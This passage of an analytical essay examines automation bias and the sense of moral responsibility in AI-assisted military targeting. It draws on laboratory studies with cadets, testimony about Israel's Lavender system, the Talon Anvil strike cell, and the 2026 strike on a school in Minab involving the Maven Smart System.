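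People may also trust a machine on some questions and not on others. Participants in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, were wary of a robot adviser. "I do not trust the morals of a computer," one wrote. Another called it "useful for intel" but did not particularly trust its advice. Someone like this might refuse to let software decide whether a strike was justified, yet accept its finding that the man in the house was a militant, which is the kind of answer target-recommendation tools mostly provide.

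### Training and experience

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier nine-country survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. On the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer from the picture, the cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer about 8 percent of the time and the civilians about 18 percent. The 95 percent intervals, 4 to 12 and 15 to 21, don't overlap.

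The cadets were also much better at the task than the civilians, so military training may not explain the gap in errors. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52 percent, barely better than guessing. The gap in errors remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, age and knowledge of AI. Still, the civilians had answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the researchers accept that they can't prove training was the cause.

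The same study reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure does not show that cadets ignored good advice nearly half the time. The total used to calculate it matches the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was wrong. The count of rejections also seems to include people who kept a first answer that already agreed with the AI.

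People who know a little about AI may defer to it more than those who know less or more. Among the 9,000 adults in the earlier survey, the estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that beginners overrate AI, though less switching is better only if the advice is wrong.

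Experience does not reliably prevent automation bias either. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* found that interfaces contribute to it even among highly trained users such as pilots, and Cummings reports conflicting evidence on whether training reduces it. The evidence for accountability is better. In a flight simulator experiment, people who were told they would have to justify their performance made fewer automation errors and did better overall.

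### From the laboratory to the target room

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of civilians by arguing that fairly junior staff identify aircraft and that there was no reason to expect those staff to differ from the public. Their later study with West Point found a difference of more than half between civilians and future officers. In that task, at least, results from civilians understated how well future officers perform.

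The cadets are imperfect stand-ins too. They were students answering a survey that took about twelve minutes, for a small amount of course credit. They had no commander shouting for targets, and nobody would die if they were wrong. The conditions of the experiments also differ from one another and from B.'s account:

| | Share of advice that was wrong | Time for each case | What people could check it against |
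|---|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | About half | No limit | Memory of a photograph |
| Kahn and colleagues | About half | 7 or 10 seconds | A guide to wing and tail shapes |
| Hua and colleagues | 8% | 2, 5 or 10 seconds' viewing | Memory of two faces |
| Tatasciore and colleagues | 25% | Up to 25 seconds | Figures on the screen |
| B.'s account of Lavender | About 10%, by the army's own sample | About 20 seconds | A voice |

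Real reviewers probably have some advantages over the participants in the drone experiment, since they may speak the language, know the area and be able to ask for more intelligence. But a tired officer who rarely learns whether a dead man was really a militant has little chance to discover that the software is often wrong. Nobody knows how these differences add up, so the experiment's percentages shouldn't be applied to real reviewers, and they are not evidence that two-thirds of Lavender's mistakes got past its reviewers.

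The broader tendencies are more likely to hold for military officers, because they don't depend on civilian life. People defer to the machine when they are unsure, and they check a case less carefully when the screen marks it as certain. An army could plant known errors among working officers' files to measure how often they do either.

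## Whether fast approval weakens the sense of responsibility

Critics of fast approval also argue that quick reviews of machine recommendations act as a moral buffer, so people approve deaths that would otherwise have troubled them. Planting errors in officers' files would measure how many mistakes they miss, but not whether they feel that they have killed someone. The critics' claim has five parts, and each predicts something that researchers could check.

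1. The machine seems to have decided already, so approving a file feels like letting something continue. If so, people should feel less responsible for a strike that software recommended than for an identical strike they proposed themselves from the same evidence.
2. A brief check leaves no time to picture the person. Felt responsibility should then rise with review time, as long as there is something more to look at.
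3. Repetition makes approvals routine. A reviewer's hundredth approval should weigh less than the first, even if both took equally long. If approvals weigh more as they add up, this part of the claim is wrong.
4. A score recasts a death as part of an acceptable error rate. Reviewers who see a score should feel less responsible for a mistaken strike than reviewers who see the same evidence in words.
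5. Responsibility spreads along the chain. People should feel less responsible when they know that others check the target before or after them.

Only the lack of time and the repetition depend on speed. The other factors could be present in an hour-long review, so an army could slow its approvals and still leave much of the moral buffer in place.

### How approval felt to the officers

The best-known testimony comes from Yuval Abraham's article on Lavender. B.'s remark about adding nothing as a human fits the idea that the machine had already decided. But the remark is about usefulness, and a person can do nothing useful and still feel terrible. Abraham's sources also said that once the army approved the sweeping use of Lavender, it essentially asked them to treat the system's decisions as orders. A soldier who considered the matter settled because he felt bound by an order was responding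 to his commanders rather than to the machine.

C., another of the officers, said that if a strike fell through, "you immediately move on to the next target", because another 36,000 were waiting. C. was describing indifference to a missed strike. That indifference might mean approvals had become routine, but a long list of targets could also cause it without making people careless about those killed.

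B. called the work statistical, neat and "very dry". The source who said "mistakes were treated statistically" was describing a protocol. That protocol could well have changed how those involved felt about a mistaken death, but the source didn't say that it had.

The account of the officer who added about 1,200 names to the home-tracking software is the most revealing, because the officer later saw the decision differently. At the time, adding the names "made sense to me", and it seemed like a serious decision only in retrospect. Checking 1,200 people for 20 seconds each would have taken nearly seven hours, and another source described copying and pasting names from the target system's lists. So if there was a buffer, it may have come less from reviewing each person quickly than from adding 1,200 people at once. The officer may also have had a change of mind after learning what happened to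 the families, or after becoming disturbed that the army left such a choice to someone of fairly low rank.

One source was surprised that the army would bomb a house to kill an ordinary soldier and called such men "garbage targets". The phrase is dehumanising, but the source was still thinking about right and wrong, and considered these strikes more ethical than toppling evacuated high-rises as a deterrent.

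These remarks suggest a moral buffer, but they can't establish that speed caused it. Fast approval coincided with grief and anger, a much higher limit on civilian deaths, and superiors shouting for targets, any of which could have made killing easier. B. said that the machine made it easier, but attributed this to its coldness rather than to the 20 seconds. There are also no comparable interviews with officers who spent hours on each target.

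People who fear blame also have a reason to describe the machine as the one that acted. Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino (2026), in *Exploring human-autonomous interactions*, summarise an experiment by Petersen and Almor that varied only the wording of stories in which an AI system caused harm. Readers assigned responsibility significantly differently when the wording was that "Dr. AI advised" somebody than when it was that people used the system to advise them. This was especially true of readers with little experience of such systems. B.'s phrase "The machine did it coldly" also makes the machine the one that acted. B. may have felt that way at the time, or may have found this way of talking about the killing afterwards.

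### Experiments with cadets

The experiments that most closely resemble military target approval come from Belgium's Royal Military Academy, where Adriana Salatino and colleagues have soldiers act as drone operators. In one experiment, reported in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 cadets and officers decided whether to attack a group of enemies when civilians, allies or infrastructure might be at risk. They had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without an AI recommendation. After seeing the outcome, they rated their responsibility for the decision from −100 (not at all) to 100 (fully).

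The average responsibility rating was 75 without the AI and 69 with it. It was 73 when participants had 15 seconds and 71 when they had 4. Both differences were statistically significant, and the team had already linked AI support to a weaker sense of responsibility in a paper in *Scientific Reports*. But on a 200-point scale, the AI lowered the rating by only about six points and the shorter time by between two and three, and participants in every condition still felt largely responsible.

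The lower ratings didn't come with more attacks, either. Salatino and colleagues report only one effect on attack decisions, that of the scenario. They also report no interaction between the AI and the time limit, so they found no sign that haste matters more when a machine is involved. Even their slower condition was shorter than B.'s 20 seconds, so the study doesn't show what would happen if a reviewer had an hour.

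An earlier pilot study varied the help instead of the time. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, showed 31 cadets a radar grid with groups of allied soldiers and, on two-thirds of the trials, an enemy. If the cadets held fire, the enemy would kill five allies. If they attacked, they might kill any allies who were close by. The cadets worked with three displays:

- a basic one that marked the area around the enemy
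- one that added a coloured scale of the risk to allies
- one that recommended whether to attack, based on which choice would lose fewer allies on average.

With twenty allies nearby, each with a 20 percent chance of dying, an attack would kill four on average. That is fewer than five, so the software recommended attacking.

Responsibility ratings averaged 84 with the basic display, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation, though the drop from 72 to 59 was just short of statistical significance. The drop from 84 to 72 is the most relevant to targeting scores, because the scale made no recommendation. A summary of the danger was apparently enough to make cadets feel less responsible, as the argument about scores predicts. But the scale also saved them a calculation, so they may have felt less responsible simply because they did less of the work.

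The same study used an indirect measure called intentional binding. When people deliberately cause something, they tend to underestimate the time between their action and its result, and psychologists treat a larger underestimate as a sign of a stronger feeling of control. The cadets estimated the time between their key press and a tone, and the amount of help made no significant difference to their estimates. Perhaps they felt equally in control when they pressed the key and concluded only later, when asked, that they had shared the decision. Or the measure may be too narrow, since the cadet's own key press produced the tone whatever the software had recommended. An earlier flight-simulator experiment that Salatino and colleagues cite found weaker binding with more automation.

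### When approval is the only option

The number of available choices mattered a great deal, but only at the extreme, in an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026). 274 people supervised a delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and an AI left six, four, two or one of them selectable. Participants had seven seconds to choose, and the last emergency always ended in a crash.

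People with one selectable action felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt that they had understood less and done less to cause the crash. It made no difference whether the others had two, four or six options. Participants could always reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions, and being able to refuse evidently didn't make the people with one option feel responsible. They didn't compensate by rating the developer as more responsible.

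B. could formally approve or reject each target, but once B. had heard a man's voice, the protocol gave B. no grounds to reject him, which is close to having only one option. If the drone experiment is any guide, this part of the protocol may have weakened B.'s sense of responsibility more than the short check did. The experiment isn't a close match, since a crashed delivery drone is a much smaller harm and nobody was really flying one.

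### Feeling at the time and judgement afterwards

*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) offers a possible explanation for why the officer thought again about the 1,200 names. In the second experiment, participants pressed a key, a computer said "left" or "right", and a game character moved that way to win or lose points. Intentional binding suggested that the 47 people in the analysis felt they had caused the voice but not the movement that followed. When asked directly, though, people mostly said they had caused the movement if they had chosen its direction. They mostly said they had not if they had only pressed the spacebar and the computer had picked the direction at random.

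An officer who hands a list to a tracking system might likewise feel little at the time and later recognise the strikes as the result of a choice. Harming a game character is very different from bombing a house, but the designers of a targeting tool could act on the finding by making reviewers stop and say what they are about to cause. That would take time, and a prompt that appears hundreds of times a day could become routine.

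### A machine or a colleague

The sense of responsibility can weaken even when no machine is involved. Didion and colleagues modelled their work on an experiment in which one person's key press signalled another person to act. In that experiment, neither the leader nor the follower showed binding for the final outcome.

People may even feel more responsible when working with an AI than with another person. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four studies with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful lending mistake, but weren't told who was at fault. When they imagined being on the team themselves, they took 7 to 10 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, if their teammate was an AI rather than a human. When they judged somebody else, the difference was 9 to 14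 points. Participants saw the AI as having less freedom to act, so they saw the human as the one who could have acted differently.

*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found a much smaller difference in the same direction. When someone followed selfish advice, observers shifted about two points more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI one.

These results are compatible with the Belgian ones because the comparisons differ. Salatino's cadets felt less responsible with an AI than when they decided alone, while the bank studies compared an AI teammate with a human one. Both findings would hold if any help weakens the sense of responsibility and human help weakens it more. In a target room, the realistic alternative to software is usually a file that other analysts wrote, so replacing those analysts with a machine might make the approver feel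 more responsible. But the bank studies involved imagined loan decisions, with no officer giving orders.

*Only giving orders?* used intentional binding to measure people's sense of agency. It was weaker in people who acted on orders than in people who chose freely, whether or not the action gave someone a shock. It was also weaker in people who gave the orders than in people who chose and acted for themselves. So when one person commands and another carries out the act, neither may fully feel that the act was their own. Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, write that splitting an operation among several people in a hierarchy spreads responsibility, and that this may loosen restraints on antisocial behaviour.

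Military life may lower soldiers' baseline sense of agency. Junior cadets in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* had a reduced sense of agency even when they were free to choose. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, officer cadets who disobeyed orders had a weaker sense of agency than civilians who disobeyed, even when their disobedience helped someone. The second finding matters for a tool whose recommendations soldiers treat as orders, because rejecting a recommended target is then disobedience.

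### Systematic killing and practical judgement

Laboratory tasks last about an hour, but some critics worry more about effects on institutions and people over years. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) dispute the argument that autonomous weapons would make war more humane by removing the emotion and uncertainty that lead soldiers to break the rules. They point to the history of systematic killing, which they associate as much with calm, orderly procedures as with rage. According to a Utrecht University summary, their comparisons include how the Nazis classified people.

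Renic and Schwarz, writing about autonomous weapons, argue that the system dehumanises both its operators and its targets. In their view, as targeting becomes a computerised routine, operators lose authority, control and a sense of responsibility, and the people they target become objects without rights. In Tank's *Elke Schwarz*, Schwarz extends the argument to Lavender and the Gospel. Schwarz argues that these tools leave a human in place but embed that person in a fast chain of technical steps that wears away moral restraint.

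The history is good evidence that removing anger is not enough to make killing moral. It is weaker evidence that routines cause atrocities. The Nazis classified people to persecute and murder them, so the routine served an existing policy. Lawful militaries also need routines, including those that make reviewers check for civilians. How the argument applies to a particular tool depends on what its routine leads people to stop noticing.

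A related worry is moral deskilling, the loss of moral judgement through lack of practice. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026) connects it with routinisation and dehumanisation, terms it takes from the psychologist Herbert Kelman. The argument is roughly that deciding whether a rule fits an unusual case takes practical judgement, which people acquire by making such decisions and living with the results. If software supplies the answer, they stop practising and then depend on the software most in the unusual cases, where it is least reliable.

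Something like this happens to manual skills. A study of airline pilots cited by Lo Bue and colleagues found that cockpit automation eroded their fine control of the aircraft. There is much less evidence about moral skills. The cadets in the radar experiment made slightly more of the choices with the lowest expected losses when software recommended them (96 percent) than when they saw only the risk scale (93 percent), but this measures how well people decide with the tool. A test for deskilling would take the tool away from officers after months of use and compare them with officers who had never had it. The risk may be greatest for young analysts who start their careers with the software and never learn to build a target file by hand.

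### The case for a cold machine

B.'s preference for a statistical mechanism over a grieving soldier is a serious reply to critics of this kind, because a strong sense of responsibility doesn't guarantee restraint. A soldier who wants revenge may feel entirely responsible for a strike and be glad of it. Civilians are better off with a statistical tool if it lists fewer of them as targets than angry people would, even if the person approving the list feels nothing.

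The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller made a fuller version of this argument in 2023, objecting that critics of autonomous weapons imagine a far calmer and more rational soldier than real ones. Schwarz and Renic replied to Heller in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025). The dispute is partly about which emotions matter, since grief can make a soldier vengeful, while pity and doubt sometimes make a soldier stop.

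B.'s argument is weaker because grieving people still chose the threshold, the definition of a Hamas operative and the number of civilians who could die in a strike. Lavender then applied the threshold and the definition to the whole population. Vengeful officers who set a low threshold can therefore put thousands of the wrong people on a list, many more than a vengeful analyst could misjudge with a single file.

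People may also choose a machine because they want to feel less responsible. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants who involved an AI in dividing money gave the other person significantly less, and those who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it. Because participants chose whether to use the AI, it may not have made anyone more selfish; some may have wanted an excuse for a choice they already preferred. An army that adopts a tool in the weeks after a massacre could have a similar motive. If so, the weaker sense of responsibility would be partly a cause of the fast approvals as well as a result.

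### Distress among drone crews

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on people who supervise groups of drones, says that research on remote operators contradicts the idea that distance and technology reliably protect people from guilt. The research concerns moral injury, which is lasting distress over having done or witnessed something that violates one's own values. Operators may see people up close on a screen without being able to help them. They also lack the sense of moral permission that combatants tend to get from being in danger themselves.

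The opening example in Renic and Schwarz also fits poorly with a simple theory of buffers. Claude Eatherly, an American pilot, played a relatively minor role in the bombing of Hiroshima, as one of a long chain of people using the most destructive machine yet built. Yet he felt immense guilt, and he was a psychiatric patient when the philosopher Günther Anders wrote to him.

Such evidence shows that machinery does not always numb the people who use it. It is less relevant to Lavender, because a drone operator can watch a person moving about, whereas an officer doing B.'s check heard a voice. If drone crews are troubled because they see people up close, a review that never shows the person could well protect the reviewer from that distress, as the critics fear.

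Distress is also a poor measure of how responsible someone feels. People can be distressed by a death that was entirely someone else's fault, and someone who accepts full responsibility for a strike can feel no distress because they think it was right. Counting diagnoses among intelligence officers would therefore not show whether fast approval weakens their sense of responsibility. Researchers would have to ask officers about guilt over particular approvals, and ask again years later.

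### Talon Anvil

An American strike cell called Talon Anvil carried out fast and careless strikes in Syria without a machine to produce its target list. Stars and Stripes (2021), relaying a New York Times investigation, reported that the cell worked around the clock from 2014 to 2019, at times with fewer than 20 people, and launched thousands of bombs and missiles at Islamic State targets. The vast majority of the targets were fighters. But the cell repeatedly got around the rules meant to protect civilians, and people who had worked with the cell blamed "the rush to destroy enemies", according to Common Dreams' *Stomach-Wrenching Report Reveals Secret US Strike Command's High Civilian Death Toll* (2021).

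The Week's summary of the *New York Times* report says the cell's members chose targets by sorting through drone footage and intelligence from Kurdish and Syrian allies. The highest-ranking enlisted Delta Force soldier on duty, often a sergeant, could order a strike. So nobody there could feel that software had already made the decision. Responsibility was also hard to spread, because one soldier gave the order and the team was small. Like the Israeli units, however, the cell made hasty, repeated decisions at a low level of authority.

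Talon Anvil therefore shows that careless approval doesn't require AI, but it doesn't rule out that AI makes the problem worse. A small team watching video can examine a limited number of places in a shift, while Lavender could supply tens of thousands of names to officers who were just as rushed.

Testimony about the cell also describes the effect of routine more clearly than anything from the Lavender officers. FRBIU's *US army knowingly bombed civilians in Iraq and Syria*, a fiercely partisan account of the same investigation, mentions a former Air Force intelligence officer who saw the cell's tactics kill so many civilians that he eventually grew jaded and accepted the deaths as part of the job. Repetition dulled his reaction even though he had seen what the strikes did.

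## American use of Maven and the strike on the school in Minab

Talon Anvil's soldiers chose targets by watching drone footage. By the time the United States attacked Iran in February 2026, American military staff had the Maven Smart System, which supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in the war, according to Foreign Policy In Focus. On the first day of the war, a missile attack on a primary school in the southern city of Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The published evidence points first to an old mistake in a military database, though critics soon blamed AI, and Maven may have helped turn that mistake into a strike.

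### From a detection to a proposed strike

"Maven" can mean Project Maven, a Pentagon programme founded in 2017 that trains software to recognise objects in images and video, or the Maven Smart System, the platform on which staff see those detections and plan attacks. When a drone films a truck and the software marks it with a yellow box, a person has to validate the label, select the truck as a target and order the attack. Before the order, according to CSIS, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or weapons for the strike. American commanders must also weigh the law and the risk to civilians, but CSIS doesn't describe where on the screen they do so.

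Validating the label can confirm that an object is a truck, but not who is driving it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, gives an example from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, about 300 metres from the raid, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat said that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but people wrongly judged it to be a threat.

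A deliberate target, such as a building that planners listed years ago, needs no yellow box because a database already records what it is. Albergotti (2026) writes in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Maven can suggest possible targets and help staff rank them. Its language model, Anthropic's Claude, scans and summarises documents. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran.

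An analyst who validates a truck as a target at least looks at a recent picture of it. A building already on a target list may have been labeled many years ago, and analysts can rely on that label without looking again unless the procedure requires a new check.

### How a school stayed on record as a naval site

The school, Shajareh Tayyebeh, stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside the base. In satellite images analysed by Amnesty International, a wall separating the two appears between 2013 and 2016 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). By 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media, according to a Reuters investigation cited by Air Force Times.

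American records still listed the building as a naval facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report on the error. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

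That database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its replacement is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one.

The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery was also seven years old. Its age can't be the whole explanation, because a picture from about 2019 would have shown a wall that had been there for at least three years. Somebody still had to notice the wall and ask what was behind it, which is roughly what the analyst who left the note seems to have done.

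### The strike and the death toll

American and Israeli strikes began across Iran at 9.45 a.m. local time on 28 February. The provincial governor said the school was struck at 10.45, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). Between 170 and 264 pupils were at the school. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes three missiles hitting the compound in rapid succession, while a UN fact-finding mission counted two cruise missiles hitting the school.

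The New York Times (2026) found that a precision strike had damaged the school at around the same time as the attacks on the naval base. The precision suggests that planners had chosen the building, rather than that a missile had gone astray because of a technical fault.

They had probably chosen the compound well before the war. Former military leaders told Albergotti that it would have been a deliberate target, likely from a list that the United States had compiled over decades. US Central Command maintains that list, and military lawyers scrutinise it. The decision was therefore unlike the one about the moving vehicle in Syria, which a commander had only moments to make.

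Published death tolls vary a good deal. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives the counts by Minab's prosecutor and by the UN mission. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) mentions a separate UN communication from July. The television station KEYT reports the figures from Iranian state media. In an April article, *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), the law professor Rebecca Crootof uses a higher total than the UN's.

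| Deaths | Who gave the figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 156, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers | Minab's prosecutor | Shalev |
| 157, including 123 children | UN fact-finding mission | Shalev; EconoTimes |
| At least 165 | Legal analysis of the strike | Just Security |
| At least 168 | UN communication in July, citing information received | EconoTimes |
| At least 175 | Crootof | Crootof |
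| 182 (168 children and 14 adults) | Iranian state media | KEYT |

The UN mission's figure of 157 is probably the best of these, because independent investigators made the count months after the attack and it almost matches the local prosecutor's. The number 168 appears both as a total and as a count of children alone, so someone may have confused the two.

### Stale data or too much trust in Maven

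The first officials to speak about the cause of the error told The New York Times in March that it probably resulted from a common human mistake in wartime and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. The Washington Post (2026) similarly reported that the target list probably contained an intelligence error.

Albergotti made this case most fully a week later. Analysts had failed to recognise subtle changes in satellite images, such as the new walls and a separate entrance. Even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school, but analysts had missed such public information or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti thought AI would be unlikely to make those errors, because it can take in far more information than people can.

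Crootof also objected to blaming AI, but for a different reason, arguing that the Pentagon's process for choosing targets was at fault. The department had hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm under a 2022 plan, but under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth it scrapped the policies and eliminated the positions. Crootof did not entirely absolve the software, because feeding bad data into an AI system produces bad results faster and with added confidence.

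Bloomberg then reported a larger role for Maven, citing people involved in the Pentagon's unreleased internal review. According to EconoTimes' summary, these people said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven included it among its recommended targets for the first day. Some Central Command personnel trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts now took minutes. Civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site. Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and to decisions about their team's role.

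These explanations are mostly compatible. The database was wrong, Maven repeated the mistake, and staff who might have caught it either trusted the recommendation or no longer had the job. Bloomberg's account does undercut Albergotti's conclusion that the speculation about AI had "turned out to be wrong". Its sources also seem to have been closer to the inquiry, but they are anonymous. People under investigation may want to put some of the blame on Maven, and people who built or bought it may want to blame the analysts.

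If Bloomberg's sources are right about the overconfidence, the mistake was a subtle kind of automation bias. Maven apparently had no evidence about the building beyond the military's own records, so its recommendation was not further evidence that the building was a naval site. But an officer who saw the site in the database and then saw Maven recommend it could easily think that two sources agreed.

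The military might have struck the school even without Maven, since the building had been in the records for years and forces were attacking the base next door anyway. But CSIS writes that the roughly 1,000 targets on the first day were ten times as many as had been possible before Maven. If planners had been limited to 100, one building at a provincial naval base might not have made the list. In that case, Maven could have contributed to the deaths by letting the military attack lower-priority targets, even if Maven copied every record correctly. This is speculative, since nobody has published where the school ranked.

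Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) points away from automation bias. It relays a CNN story that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state and has reason to choose the harshest wording, but CNN did the reporting. If the story is accurate, officers did not defer to computers in every case. They accepted recommendations but overrode warnings, and both choices avoided delays in working through the target list.

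Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026). That may be true in a narrow sense, since software that recommends a mislabelled building may be working as its designers intended.

David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. EconoTimes notes that this was his own assessment. He is very likely right, but Bloomberg never reported that Maven ordered the attack, and his statement doesn't explain what the person who approved the strike had looked at beforehand.

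### What a longer review could have caught

None of these accounts gives the review time for the school. A single figure might be misleading anyway, because different people reviewed the site over several years. It is easier to say what evidence existed and what a reviewer would have needed to find it.

| Evidence that the building was a school | What a reviewer needed |
|---|---|
| A wall and a separate entrance | Satellite images from different years |
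| A website, social media and a business listing | An internet search |
| The analyst's 2019 note | Access to a separate intelligence tool |
| Children arriving that morning | Live video of the site |

More time with the same file would have helped a reviewer very little, because they could have studied its naval label and old photograph at length without learning that the building was a school. A ten-minute online search would probably have been enough to find that out.

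Checking 1,000 targets for ten minutes each would take about 167 hours, which 17 people could finish in one ten-hour day. According to Albergotti, people would normally review targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, so there would have been time for the check. This calculation is optimistic, because staff on classified networks can't always search the internet freely, some would need to know Persian, and many civilian buildings have no website. But it suggests that the military had enough staff and time for a basic check of every first-day target.

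Extra time wouldn't have closed one gap in the usual procedure. Computer-vision analysis, which compares satellite images pixel by pixel, was the check most likely to reveal the problem, but it took place only if someone noticed something odd and requested it. A reviewer who saw only one image had little reason to do so. Military experts told Albergotti it was unclear whether anyone had requested the analysis for Minab.

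American doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign, The Decoder reports. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it started the vetting process.

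Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. This problem is different from haste, because an army that has lost its targeting specialists can fail to notice a school even when it gives each file plenty of time.

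The Minab strike is therefore weaker evidence against fast approval than it first appears, because the mistake went uncorrected for years when nobody was in a hurry. It is much better evidence that reviewers tend not to question a target's identity once it is on the list, and that software can very quickly reuse an old label in a new war. Nothing published so far shows how responsible the people who approved the strike felt, so the case neither supports nor refutes the idea of a moral buffer.

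### The unreleased inquiry and the UN's finding

A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. KEYT reports that within a week, after two initial phases of review, evidence was emerging that outdated intelligence was at least partly to blame. The Pentagon then gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command. Egypt Independent reports that the general submitted an initial version in April, according to members of Congress, and that Central Command held on to it. An official told KEYT that the delay occurred because the failures went back years and needed further examination.

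In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its probe into the school strike, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In October, senior officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). By 26 November, after the elections, the Pentagon had still not released its findings, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

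The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran was the first to reach a public conclusion. In September it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes, Lotz (2026) reported for Axios in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than the proof a criminal court would need. Shalev writes that the investigators contacted Washington three times and received no reply.

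News reports disagree about which war crime the mission found in the school strike. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, and Shalev both quote the mission as naming "launching an indiscriminate attack", while EconoTimes quotes "making a civilian object the object of an attack". The mission also condemned a strike on a sports centre in the town of Lamerd, and some reporters may have confused the two findings.

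Anzalone writes that the mission considered the attack on the school building intentional and rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base had hit it by accident. This is compatible with the stale-data explanation, because forces can deliberately aim at a building that they wrongly believe is a naval facility. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that investigators thought American forces had acted recklessly, which fits such a mistake better than a decision to kill schoolchildren.

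Whether the strike was lawful then depends heavily on what the attackers did to check the target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The introduction to Boothby's legal analysis, *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026), asks why Iran put a school next to a military facility. That is a fair question about Iran's duties to its own civilians, but it doesn't excuse an attacker from checking, and the school's closeness to a base was a reason to check more carefully.

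### Central Command's response

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and insisted that humans approved the strike, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. His remark about human approval probably referred to American strikes in general, because the military had not accepted responsibility for the strike on the school. On 19 May Cooper said that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the attack with an American missile, but this was still not a formal admission of responsibility.

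The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The platform can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command staff also use more open-source intelligence about civilian activity near targets and follow stricter procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

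The military's response to a mistake that some of its own people blamed on too much trust in AI includes more AI. This could help, because a computer can compare 1,000 addresses with maps and business listings and check the last as thoroughly as the first. Albergotti was probably right that such a comparison would have found the school. The check should work best when it uses information from outside the military's own records, because software that only rereads the database will again find a naval base at the site.

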